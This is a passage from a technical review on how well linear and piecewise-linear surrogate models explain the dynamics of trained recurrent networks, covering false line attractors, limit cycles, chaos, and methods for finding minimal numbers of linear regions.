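A separate problem is that a surrogate can be wrong at states that no trial visits. Deleting the linearization at −0.9575 from the nearest-point surrogate of $\tanh(2x)$ changes nothing on trials that start from positive values. From −0.1, however, the altered surrogate moves to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.8 and then towards minus infinity, while the network settles at −0.9575. Held-out trials will not reveal the fault if they also start from positive values.

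Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that flexible models without suitable built-in structure generally fail in basins of attraction from which they have no data. This seriously limits models fitted to brain recordings, but it matters less for models of a trained network, because an analyst can start the network from any state and collect data there.

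Disturbances also reveal faults that do not show up in ordinary activity. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), the highest-scoring model fitted to a simulated zebrafish relied on recurrent connections that the simulation did not contain, and its score did not reveal this. When the researchers pushed the system into a saturated state and let it relax, the model oscillated spuriously and decayed at the wrong rates. A second model, restricted to the simulation's actual connections but with their strengths left free, closely followed the true relaxation. This improvement is not surprising, because the restriction ruled out the false connections.

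Finally, a surrogate can accurately approximate the network it was trained with, but that network may differ from the one we want to understand. The JSLDS of Smith and colleagues closely followed its co-trained GRU, but that GRU had marginally stable fixed points, while the standard GRU had stable fixed points at the corners.

The table shows what each method offers on the six claims.

| Claim | Nearest-point linearization | JSLDS | rSLDS fitted to hidden states | A ReLU network's own regions |
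|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step predictions | Good near the points, often poor elsewhere | Not reported separately | Fitted directly when the states are visible | Exact |
| Rollouts | Often diverge | Trained and measured | Need a separate test | Exact |
| Task output | Needs a separate test | Trained | Needs a separate test | Exact |
| Fixed points, stability and basins | Points and eigenvalues accurate, list perhaps incomplete, basins untested | Expansion points pushed towards fixed points, basins untested | Approximate, need a separate test | Exact in principle, but a search may miss some |
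| Response away from the fitted trajectories | Reliable only close to the points | Untested | Depends on the recorded states | Exact |
| Describes the original network | Yes | No, if co-training changed it | Yes | Yes |

The last column applies only when the network to be explained is itself a ReLU network.

### A line attractor that is not there

Two networks can perform the same task through different mechanisms, and a fitted model may not distinguish them. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, demonstrated this with two linear networks that integrate an input $u$ over time. Both have the form

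$$\tau\dot z = -z + Jz + bu$$

An eigenvalue of 1 in $J$ means perfect memory here, and a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ below 1 gives a mode with time constant $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. A shorter version of the paper, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, specifies the weights of the networks, which have 500 units each. The first network is an approximate line attractor with one eigenvalue of 0.999 and the rest at 0.2, so one mode has a time constant of 1,000$\tau$ and the others 1.25$\tau$. The second passes activity along a chain of 500 patterns, with extra connections from every pattern to the last one. All its eigenvalues are zero, and an input persists only for as long as the signal takes to travel down the chain.

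Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear system with five latent dimensions. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well. The researchers then computed a "line attractor score" that Nair and colleagues had used for their recordings from the mouse hypothalamus:

$$\log_2(\hat\tau_1/\hat\tau_2)$$

where $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants of the fitted system. Nair and colleagues treated scores above 1 as signs of an approximate line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, which means that the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The networks' own weights give scores of about 9.6 for the line attractor and exactly 0 for the chain.

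A delay line makes the reason plain. Suppose that the first of $n$ units copies the input and every other unit copies its neighbour's previous value. The sum of all the units, $y_t$, is the total of the last $n$ inputs. If a trial starts from zero and lasts at most $n$ steps, the sum follows

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + u_t$$

This is a perfect integrator with an eigenvalue of 1. An analyst who sees only $y$ would fit this equation with no error, both one step ahead and in a rollout. But the network's eigenvalues are all zero, and each input disappears from its state after $n$ steps. A disturbance would reveal the difference. Adding 1 to the last unit raises $y$ for a single step, whereas the fitted model predicts a permanent rise.

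A five-dimensional linear model can match a long memory only with a large eigenvalue, because a chain of five units is too short to hold a signal for long.

Qian and colleagues found that the fit mostly errs by adding slow modes that the original network lacks. When the original network was a nearly perfect, symmetric line attractor, the fit recovered it even from a small sample of units. The false slow modes came from networks with feedforward structure, including some with low-rank weights. In one rank-2 network, recording 5% of the units produced one false slow direction, and in a rank-3 network it produced two. In nonlinear networks, the same problem can produce false fixed points and limit cycles. These results show that the score cannot establish a line attractor in the hypothalamus, though they do not show that the hypothalamus lacks one. Qian and colleagues recommend testing for one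 by directly perturbing the activity.

A surrogate can fit well even when only some units are recorded. *CORNN* (2023) describes fitting a recurrent network to another whose units were subsampled by 10%, with slightly mismatched time constants. The fitted network still reproduced the observed units' activity in a trial with a new disturbance. However, the paper advises interpreting the fitted weights as functional connections rather than the real ones.

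An analyst of an artificial network can record every unit. For linear networks driven by noise, Qian and colleagues derive the matrix that their fitting method reaches after a very long recording:

$$\hat A = PJSP^\top\,(PSP^\top + \rho I)^{-1}$$

$P$ selects the recorded units, $S$ is the covariance of the whole network's activity, and $\rho$ is the regularization strength. If the recording includes every unit, $P$ is the identity matrix, $\hat A$ approaches $J$ as $\rho$ goes to zero, and the false line attractor disappears.

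Dimension reduction can bring it back. If $P$ projects the activity onto its leading principal components, which are eigenvectors of $S$, the formula simplifies at $\rho = 0$ to

$$\hat A = PJP^\top$$

The eigenvalues of this smaller matrix need not be eigenvalues of $J$. Suppose two units receive independent noise of equal strength. The second excites the first with a weight of 10, and there are no other connections, so both eigenvalues of $J$ are zero. The first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance. A one-dimensional model of this component has an eigenvalue of 0.98 and a time constant of about 51$\tau$. In this case a rollout exposes the error, because the model predicts that 91% of the component's value will remain after 5$\tau$, but on average only 4% remains in the network.

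Qian and colleagues note that choosing the dimension by variance explained, as is usual, would give at most two dimensions for their integrators. Fitting an rSLDS to a few principal components of a fully recorded network could therefore lead to the same mistake.

Methods that compute Jacobians from the weights avoid the mistake, but their results can still be misread. In the delay line, the Jacobian is exact, and its powers $J^k$ show the signal moving along the line for $n$ steps. A reader who looked only at its eigenvalues, which are all zero, might conclude that the network has no memory.

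### A slow curve instead of a line of fixed points

Marraffa and colleagues question whether even the standard example, the context-dependent integration network, has a line attractor. They describe its activity with a spectral submanifold, a curve or surface that passes through a fixed point, runs along the slow eigenvectors there, and contains every trajectory that starts on it. Many curves or surfaces may share these properties, and the spectral submanifold is the smoothest.

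A two-variable system shows how the construction works:

$$\dot x = -0.015\,x, \qquad \dot y = -y + x^2$$

Try a curve of the form $y = cx^2$. A trajectory stays on it only if $\dot y = 2cx\dot x$ everywhere on the curve, which gives

$$-cx^2 + x^2 = -0.03\,cx^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

The reduced model is then the equation for $x$ alone, and the curve supplies $y$. After five units of time, a trajectory has lost more than 99% of its initial distance from the curve but still has 93% of its initial $x$. On a short trial, this looks like a line attractor, and a fixed-point search with a loose tolerance would return slow points all along the curve. The system has only one fixed point, at the origin. (The construction can fail when a whole-number multiple of the slow rate equals the fast rate. With a slow rate of 0.5 in place of 0.015, the equation for $c$ has no solution.)

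In the integration network, Marraffa and colleagues estimate the curve from simulated trajectories. With the evidence switched off, the stable fixed point near the starting states has one mode much slower than the rest. They identify the slow points of the original analysis with the curve attached to this fixed point. The slow points seem to form a line attractor because the state reaches the curve quickly and then moves slowly along it towards the fixed point.

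How faithful a switching surrogate is depends on its expansion points. If the only expansion point is the true fixed point, the surrogate is a single linear system that settles in the right place, but its slow direction is a straight line. In the two-variable example, that line is the $x$ axis, so at $x = 1$ the surrogate puts $y$ at 0 instead of 1.03. If the surrogate is expanded around many slow points, its linear pieces follow the curve closely. It also reproduces the creep if each piece keeps its small constant drift.

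The JSLDS drops this drift, so if its expansion network returned slow points along the curve, the surrogate would have a true line attractor that the recurrent network lacks. The error would be about 7% of $x$ after five units of time but 31% after 25, so the agreement penalty might correct it only in long trials.

Marraffa and colleagues correctly argue that a continuous line of exact fixed points is too fragile to expect in a trained network, since a small change in the weights destroys it. But most people who report line attractors in trained networks mean approximate ones. The two accounts make nearly the same predictions for a normal trial and differ only over long delays. Marraffa and colleagues also say that linear approximations are not valid around slow points. This is too strong, because a first-order expansion that includes its constant term is accurate close to any point, although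 its eigenvalues do not show where the network will finally settle.

The distinction matters more in practice in their second memory example, a 256-unit network that has to remember an angle. Earlier work described its slow points as a ring attractor, with a separate fixed point for every angle. Marraffa and colleagues find only two fixed points on the ring, one stable and one unstable, with trajectories running from the unstable point to the stable one along both sides. Remembered angles should therefore drift slowly towards a single value. A surrogate with fixed points all round the ring would predict no drift, so running the network through a much longer delay would distinguish the two accounts.

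### Oscillations around one fixed point

A stable limit cycle is a closed trajectory that attracts nearby trajectories, and no single linear system can have one. If $d_t$ is the displacement from the fixed point, a linear system with constant input follows $d_t = Jd_{t-1}$. Multiplying every displacement by the same constant gives another solution, so scaled copies of any closed orbit are also closed orbits, and the original cannot attract them. Even an eigenvalue with a modulus of 1.01 enlarges an oscillation 2.7-fold in 100 steps and 145-fold in 500.

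A surrogate tied to one fixed point must therefore fail on networks that produce lasting sine waves. Its eigenvalues may give the right frequency, as they did for Sussillo and Barak, but they cannot explain the amplitude. In a 100-unit sine-wave network, Marraffa and colleagues find an unstable fixed point and a two-dimensional surface that contains a stable limit cycle. Their polynomial model oscillates at 1.92 Hz and the network at 1.91 Hz. Yet the mean trajectory error is about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for the integration network with its evidence switched on. A frequency difference of 0.01 Hz puts two oscillations half a cycle apart after 50 seconds, which may explain part of the error. The model captures the limit cycle well, but its rollouts do not stay aligned with the network.

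A switching system needs only two regimes to produce a limit cycle. Let the state rotate clockwise around (1, 0) in the upper half of the plane and around (−1, 0) in the lower half, and let each half-turn halve its distance from the current centre. If the state crosses the horizontal axis at a distance $r$ from the origin, on the side away from the next centre, its next crossing is at

$$r' = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r + 1)$$

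From 1, the distance goes to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and from 5 it goes to 4, 3.5 and 3.25. Both sequences approach 3. The switching rule keeps the oscillation going. Each regime on its own would spiral to rest, so someone who looked only at the eigenvalues would expect the oscillation to die out.

The JSLDS would have difficulty with a network that has one fixed point and a limit cycle. If every expansion point were that fixed point, the surrogate would be a single linear system. To reproduce the cycle, the expansion network would have to return other points and incur the fixed-point penalty, or co-training would have to change the network. Smith and colleagues did not try such a task. Their single linear system for the monkey's movements had to describe only 900 milliseconds of activity, and in that time a slowly decaying rotation can look like a sustained one.

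Noise can also sustain an orbit that the network does not have by itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to turn random noise into sequences of symbols with the statistics of a hidden Markov model. Most of their analysis concerns networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs. Without input, the activity converges to one fixed point, but noise keeps it moving around closed orbits, where it lingers in slow regions that correspond to different symbols and passes quickly between them.

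A linear system around the fixed point could not reproduce these separate clusters, because under Gaussian noise its states settle into a Gaussian distribution with a single peak. Torre and colleagues write that linearization around fixed points offers limited insight here. They instead ran many short, noisy rollouts from each part of the state space and counted the steps until the preferred symbol changed. States that took more than eight steps on average were in a slow cluster, and those that took between two and eight were in a "kick-zone", where transitions begin. They traced the transitions to a small set of units and confirmed the units' role by intervening on them.

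These ReLU networks already have exact linear regions. But a list of the regions and the fixed point does not show how noise moves the state from one cluster to the next. A surrogate for such a network must run on the same kind of noise before anyone can judge it.

### Chaotic networks

In a chaotic network, small differences between states grow exponentially on average, at a rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent. If this rate is 0.9 per unit of time, close to the Lorenz system's value, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 after 15 units of time. Even a perfect copy of the network will therefore diverge from it if their starting states differ by a rounding error, so a large rollout error is weak evidence that a surrogate is unfaithful.

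Göring and colleagues give this as one of three reasons not to judge a reconstructed system by its mean squared error. The measure also ignores long-run behaviour, and it may not register that a model lacks one of the attractors. They propose two alternatives. A statistical error compares how much time the two systems spend in each part of the state space, averaged over starting states. A topological error is the fraction of starting states from which the long-run behaviour fails to match. A match requires that

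- all the Lyapunov exponents (one for each direction) have the same signs,
- the largest exponents are close in relative terms, and
- the sets where the trajectories end up are close together.

Göring and colleagues prove that when a model lacks an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. If we remove the negative linearization from the surrogate of $\tanh(2x)$, the topological error over starting values between −1 and 1 is one half.

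These measures can also miss differences between systems. Two systems may follow the same limit cycle at the same speed but in opposite directions. They spend the same amount of time in each region of the state space and have the same Lyapunov exponents and power spectrum, but comparing one-step predictions would distinguish them. The relative comparison of the largest exponents is undefined for a perfect line attractor, where the largest exponent is zero.

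Chaos also makes gradients explode during training, because the gradients of a long rollout contain the same products of Jacobians that make trajectories diverge. A common remedy is teacher forcing, which overwrites part of the surrogate's state with the recorded data every few steps. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* examines its effect on almost-linear networks with 30 units, ten of them ReLUs, trained on the Lorenz system.

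The analysis compares teacher forcing with the likelihood of a probabilistic version of the same network, in which the region code is uncertain near a boundary. It looks at the curvature of each training objective, which measures how precisely the data seem to determine the parameters. Suppose that two regimes could explain one step, and that the first has probability $p$ given the data. If the switching probabilities do not depend on the parameters in question, the curvature of the likelihood is

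$$\mathcal{I} = p\,\mathcal{I}_1 + (1-p)\,\mathcal{I}_0 - p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)(s_1 - s_0)^\top$$

$\mathcal{I}_k$ is the curvature if regime $k$ was active, and $s_k$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood in that case. The last term subtracts the information lost by not knowing the regime. It is largest when $p$ is one half and the gradients for the two regimes point in different directions. Teacher forcing follows a single sequence of regimes and leaves this term out. In the experiments, the total curvature of the teacher-forced objective was between about ten and 1,000 times that of the likelihood, and the gap tended to grow with the uncertainty about the regimes. The excess was concentrated in a minority of directions, where error bars based on the teacher-forced objective could be far too narrow.

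Maximizing the likelihood did not improve the dynamics. The researchers fine-tuned each of 12 teacher-forced networks to maximize the likelihood of short stretches of data, using five lengths from 16 to 200 steps. Adjusting only the assumed noise levels raised the likelihood of held-out data but left the dynamics unchanged. Adjusting the weights as well raised it further, but the distribution of visited states matched the Lorenz system less closely. The largest Lyapunov exponent also fell well below its true value, so the networks became too stable.

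A likely explanation is that a model with noise can fit a short stretch of data without being chaotic, because random disturbances can supply some of the variation. The experiment covers only one chaotic system and one family of surrogates. But likelihood is also the usual objective for an rSLDS, so an analyst who uses held-out likelihood to choose among rSLDS fits to a chaotic network could choose one that is not chaotic.

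## How many linear pieces an explanation needs

A surrogate must be easier to understand than the network it replaces, as well as faithful to it. An exact copy of the network would pass every test of faithfulness but explain nothing. To judge whether a surrogate is easier to understand, an analyst can count its linear systems and check whether a person can interpret each system and the switching rule, and whether the systems correspond to anything in the task.

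| Surrogate | Number of linear systems | Form of each system | Switching rule | Correspondence with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of linearizations | One per point found | Full-size Jacobian | None | Often clear, such as one attractor per memory |
| JSLDS | From one to a continuum | Full-size Jacobian | A small neural network | Clear on the flip-flop task, with one cluster of points per memory |
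| rSLDS | $K$, set by the analyst | Small matrix in reduced coordinates | $K-1$ flat boundaries, applied in order | Needs a separate test |
| ReLU network | Up to $2^P$ for $P$ ReLU units | Full-size Jacobian | The signs of $P$ units | Clear on several tasks when $P$ is small |

The switching rule is the weak point of the JSLDS because the expansion network would need its own explanation. This hardly matters when the expansion points fall into a few clusters, as they did for three-bit memory. An analyst could then replace the expansion network with a rule that picks the nearest cluster, and measure how much worse the rollouts become. An analyst couldn't make this replacement if the points formed a continuum.

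Each boundary of an rSLDS with ten latent dimensions takes only 11 numbers to specify. But the rule applies the boundaries in order, so with four regimes, the region covered by the last one depends on all three boundaries. A boundary that mixes ten principal components also has no obvious meaning in the task.

ReLU networks have the simplest rule to state, although an analyst still has to work out what each unit's sign means. Brenner and colleagues draw the regions as a graph, with an arrow wherever the network can pass from one region to another. Such graphs connect the network to finite-state machines.

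### Why the count alone misleads

A network with 20 units, ten of them ReLUs, can have 1,024 different Jacobians, with 409,600 entries in total. There is far less to learn than the number of pieces suggests, because every Jacobian comes from the formula $J_D = A + WD$, and $A$ and $W$ together have at most 420 free entries.

An extreme case is DynaBase, a forecasting model that Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, obtained by repeatedly simplifying a model with about 10,000 parameters. DynaBase receives a recorded stretch of a system's behaviour, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and continues it. In its simplest form, the update is

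$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau)$$

where $c_\tau$ is the recorded state nearest to $z_t$. The model finds the most similar past state, looks up what happened next, and adds the current discrepancy multiplied by $\alpha$. This is a nearest-point switching system with almost as many linear pieces as recorded states, yet it has one parameter (two in the general form), and a reader can understand it in a minute. The parameter count is misleading too, because the recording is also part of the model and supplies everything it knows about the particular system.

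A network with few linear regions can still have activity that is hard to describe. The network that Brenner and Koppe trained to copy eight symbols has only two regions, but its activity in the delay region is high-dimensional. Without input, the network settles into a cycle that repeats every 100 steps.

ARC's surprise accounting measures an explanation in bits instead of pieces. A check that could have come out either way counts as one bit. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 bits for finding the larger coefficient in four of the linear pieces, and about 22 bits for the near-equality of coefficients in the other two. An explanation should not need more bits than the weights themselves contain. If each weight of the 432-parameter network takes 32 bits, that limit is 13,824 bits, so an explanation that uses at least one bit per piece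 can cover at most 13,824 pieces. By this standard, a long list of pieces is acceptable only if a short argument covers most of them at once.

### Pieces that match the task

Regions are easy to match to task events after the fact, especially when there are many regions. A fairer test is to predict the task phase from the region code on held-out trials. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* suggests other summaries of the codes, such as the time spent in each region, the rate of switching and the stability of each region's linear rule.

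One of the clearest matches between linear regions and task structure comes from SCAN, a task in which an encoder network reads a command such as "run opposite left after walk right" and a decoder network produces the actions. With 128 ReLUs in the encoder and four in the decoder, Brenner and Koppe achieved over 99% accuracy, and the decoder's regions followed the grammar. Longer commands with "and" started the decoder in different regions from those with "after". Units also changed sign when the decoder moved from one part of a compound command to the next.

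However, the encoder in this pair has up to $2^{128}$ regions, and it has to sort the commands before the decoder starts. The reverse arrangement also works, since a purely linear encoder paired with a 64-ReLU decoder reached up to 99%, but the encoder's outputs were spread over many decoder regions. In both cases, the complexity moved to the other half of the system, so anyone counting regions should count them in both halves.

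Region codes may help even with the 432-parameter network, which has too many pieces to list in full. A commenter on ARC's post examined the units that seem to compare numbers and found that, when the largest number comes before the second largest, these units have a different pattern of zeros for each gap between the two positions. The commenter also found that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a single large input, so one linear map can describe many steps. This work was unfinished and had not yet produced an estimate of the network's accuracy.

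### A lower bound from fixed points

In October 2026, Tamura and Tanaka proposed a more principled way to decide how many regions are enough. They look for a piecewise-linear network that reproduces the target dynamics while visiting as few regions as possible, and use fixed points to work out the minimum number.

Suppose the network has to reproduce $Q$ separate fixed points. Tamura and Tanaka assume that each one is isolated, lies inside a region that the trajectories visit (not on a boundary), and that $I - J_D$ is invertible in that region. If one region contained two fixed points, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both would satisfy

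$$(I - J_D)\,h = b$$

where $b$ includes any constant input. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(I - J_D)(h_1 - h_2) = 0$. Since $I - J_D$ is invertible, $h_1 = h_2$. Each region therefore contains at most one fixed point, and $Q$ fixed points need at least $Q$ regions. With $P$ ReLU units there are only $2^P$ region codes, so

$$P \ge \lceil \log_2 Q \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A network that has all $Q$ fixed points and visits exactly $Q$ regions is therefore minimal, because no piecewise-linear network with the same fixed points can visit fewer. The one-bit memory made of two units that inhibit each other has three fixed points, so it needs at least three regions and two ReLUs.

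This argument doesn't use stability, which gives a stronger bound for memories. Take two regions whose codes differ only in bit $i$. Their Jacobians differ only in column $i$. By Cramer's rule, entry $i$ of each candidate fixed point is

$$h^*_i = \frac{\det M_i}{\det(I - J_D)}$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix $I - J_D$ with $b$ in place of column $i$, and is therefore the same for both regions. Both candidates can be real fixed points only if $h^*_i$ is positive in one region and negative in the other, so the two denominators must have opposite signs. But $\det(I - J_D)$ is always positive at a stable fixed point, because each real eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes a positive factor $1 - \lambda$ and each complex pair contributes a positive product. Neighbouring regions therefore cannot both contain stable fixed points.

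The codes of any two stable fixed points must then differ in at least two bits. The codes stay distinct if we delete the same bit from each, so there can be at most $2^{P-1}$ stable fixed points. A network that stores $n$ bits at $2^n$ stable fixed points therefore needs at least $n+1$ ReLUs. In the two-unit memory, the attractors are in regions 10 and 01, which differ in both bits.

### Shrinking a larger network

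A network may be large enough to represent the dynamics but still be very hard to train. Tamura and Tanaka therefore start with a larger "parent" network, an almost-linear RNN with 20 units, ten of them ReLUs. They run it, record the regions it visits and calculate which of these contain a fixed point.

The next step is to make one ReLU linear, so that it passes negative values through unchanged. Its boundary disappears and its bit drops out of the region code, so regions that differed only in that bit merge. Repeating this with different units produces a tree of smaller and smaller descriptions.

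The search must never merge regions that contain different fixed points. If a step would merge them, the search abandons that branch, because removing more bits could not separate them again. In the two-unit memory, making the first unit linear would merge region 11, which contains the saddle, with region 01, which contains an attractor. Making the second unit linear would merge region 11 with region 10, which contains the other attractor. The rule forbids both steps, so the search stops immediately. A parent with ten ReLUs has at most 1,024 sets of units to consider, and a full search took a median of 0.2 seconds.

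Up to this point, the tree only relabels the parent's recorded trajectories. Actually making a unit linear changes the dynamics, so each selected candidate has to be retrained from the parent's weights. The activation function of the chosen units changes gradually:

$$\phi_a(x) = (1-a)\max(0, x) + a x$$

As $a$ rises from 0 to 1, so does the slope for negative values, and the kink at zero gradually disappears. This takes 200 epochs for the chaotic systems and 200 optimization steps for the memory tasks. Throughout retraining, the loss penalizes differences from the parent's states and from the signs of its remaining ReLU units. For the memory tasks, the loss also includes the task error.

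### How often it worked

Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on two- and three-bit flip-flops and on four chaotic systems. Three of these are versions of the Chua circuit, whose trajectories form three, four or five scrolls, and the fourth is the Dadras system, which has four wings. Each test started from 30 parents. The success rates are averages over all 30, counting a parent that yielded no candidate as zero.

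| System | Target fixed points | Size of the minimal model | Direct training | Reduction and retraining | Parents with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit memory | 4 stable | 4 ReLUs | 48% | 92% | 30 |
| Three-bit memory | 8 stable | 6 ReLUs | 29% | 78% | 30 |
| Three-scroll Chua | 5 | 5 regions | 23% | 82% | 26 |
| Four-scroll Chua | 7 | 7 regions | 3% | 49% | 16 |
| Five-scroll Chua | 9 | 9 regions | 3% | 8% | 5 |
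| Dadras | 5 | 6 regions | 0% | 15% | 8 |

To count as a success, a chaotic model had to visit the right number of fixed points and the stated number of regions. A memory network had to have exactly one stable fixed point near each memory and no others, but it could visit any number of regions. The memory results therefore show that a few ReLUs are enough, but they don't directly measure the smallest number of regions needed.

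The last column shows much of the reason for the weak results on the harder systems. On the four-scroll system, the 16 parents that had a candidate averaged a success rate of about 92%, so the main difficulty was finding a candidate. On the five-scroll and Dadras systems, even the few parents with candidates averaged only about 50%.

Some models also had the right number of fixed points but in the wrong places. The retrained models placed about 99%, 96% and 81% of the fixed points correctly for the three Chua systems, but only 22% for Dadras. The parent models for Dadras also misplaced many fixed points. This matters for an explanation based on fixed points, because most of the points can be wrong even when the count meets the bound exactly.

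It matters which ReLUs are made linear. In one control experiment, Tamura and Tanaka compared sets from the tree with other sets of the same size from the same parents, and retrained both without making them imitate the parent's internal states. On two-bit memory, 92% of runs with sets from the tree succeeded, against 45% with the others. On three-bit memory, the figures were 97% and 23%. Keeping the fixed points in separate regions is therefore a useful guide to which ReLUs to make linear.

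The smaller networks generally made more errors on the memory tasks than their parents. They also lacked many of the saddles in the reference solution, where each channel works independently and has stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. This gives a grid of $3^n$ fixed points for $n$ channels. The retrained networks recovered only 55% of the grid's saddles for two bits and 41% for three, but their parents had recovered even fewer (37% and 28%), so reduction did not cause the gap. A network may not need this exact grid to store the bits, since Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network had 26 fixed points instead of 27.

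Closer resemblance to the reference solution can even come with lower accuracy on the task. Successful two-bit networks recovered 83% of the whole grid when the retraining loss combined task error with agreement on the signs of the remaining ReLUs, compared with 63% when the loss used task error alone. But the networks retrained with the combined loss had the highest task error of the versions tested.

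Tamura and Tanaka estimate that finding a minimal three-bit network with the method takes about two hours of computing, including training all 30 parents. Training small networks directly at increasing sizes would take about seven and a half hours, even with the parents' fixed points as a guide to the starting size.

### Regions without fixed points

An explanation with fewer pieces is better only if the removed pieces did nothing important. The lower bound accounts only for regions with fixed points, but regions without them may still steer the state. The smallest Dadras models have five fixed points and six regions. On the memory tasks, the models reduced from the parents most often had 12 regions for two bits (with four ReLUs left) and 37 for three bits (with six left), more than the 9 and 27 points of the reference grid. Tamura and Tanaka explain that regions without fixed points can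 carry the state from one memory to another after a pulse.

The addition task gives a sharper example. Take the hand-built network with the gate $g_t = x_t + m_t - 1$, and let its running sum $s$ fade very slightly:

$$s_t = 0.9999\,s_{t-1} + \phi(g_{t-1})$$

With zero input, the only fixed point is $g = -1$, $s = 0$, in the region where the gate is closed. The candidate fixed point for the open-gate region also has $g = -1$, which lies outside that region, so it is virtual. The bound is therefore one region and no ReLUs, but no linear network can perform this task. The reduction rule would allow the gate to be made linear, and the mistake would become apparent only when retraining failed.

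Tamura and Tanaka say that their bound is necessary but not sufficient, and they test each candidate by retraining. This works if the test covers the whole task, but a network that rarely opens its gate could lose the gate and still score well on average.

### Lines of fixed points

The bound does not cover line attractors. If the factor 0.9999 in the running sum becomes exactly 1, a change too small to have much effect on a short trial, every value of $s$ is a fixed point while the gate is closed. $I - J_D$ then has no inverse, and a single region contains infinitely many fixed points.

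Brenner and Koppe explain in a footnote to their film-review results that they use "line attractor" to describe the network's behavior over the length of a review. They say that their linear models strictly have one fixed point with a very slow mode.

For a slow curve, the number of linear pieces depends on how much the curve bends and how much error the analyst accepts, not on how many approximate fixed points a numerical search returns. A straight stretch may need only one linear system, however many points the search finds there. An analyst who treated the 500 or so approximate fixed points along the curve in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' LSTM as isolated would mistakenly conclude that a piecewise-linear surrogate needs at least 500 regions and nine ReLUs.

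### The smallest model and the original network

A minimal model may also work differently from the network it came from. In three examples from the Chua systems, Tamura and Tanaka found that the reduced graph had extra connections that disappeared during retraining, leaving a model that moved along a simple chain of regions. This is an improvement if the goal is a compact model of the Chua system, but a problem if the goal is to explain the original network, because retraining has produced a different one. Co-training similarly gave Smith and colleagues' GRU eight marginally stable points in place of its stable corners.

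Minimality doesn't single out one explanation either. For the three-scroll system, 26 parents produced 141 candidates with five regions each, which is the lower bound. An analyst therefore needs another reason to prefer one, such as agreement with the parent after a disturbance.

An analyst who wants to explain the parent can stop before retraining. In one example, merging regions reduced a two-bit parent's graph from 85 visited regions to nine, all of which contain fixed points. The smaller graph correctly summarizes the parent's recorded trajectories because merging doesn't change the network. But each merged region may contain several of the parent's linear rules, so the graph shows how the network moves between memories without giving one linear system for each node. Retraining produces those linear systems, but they describe the new network.
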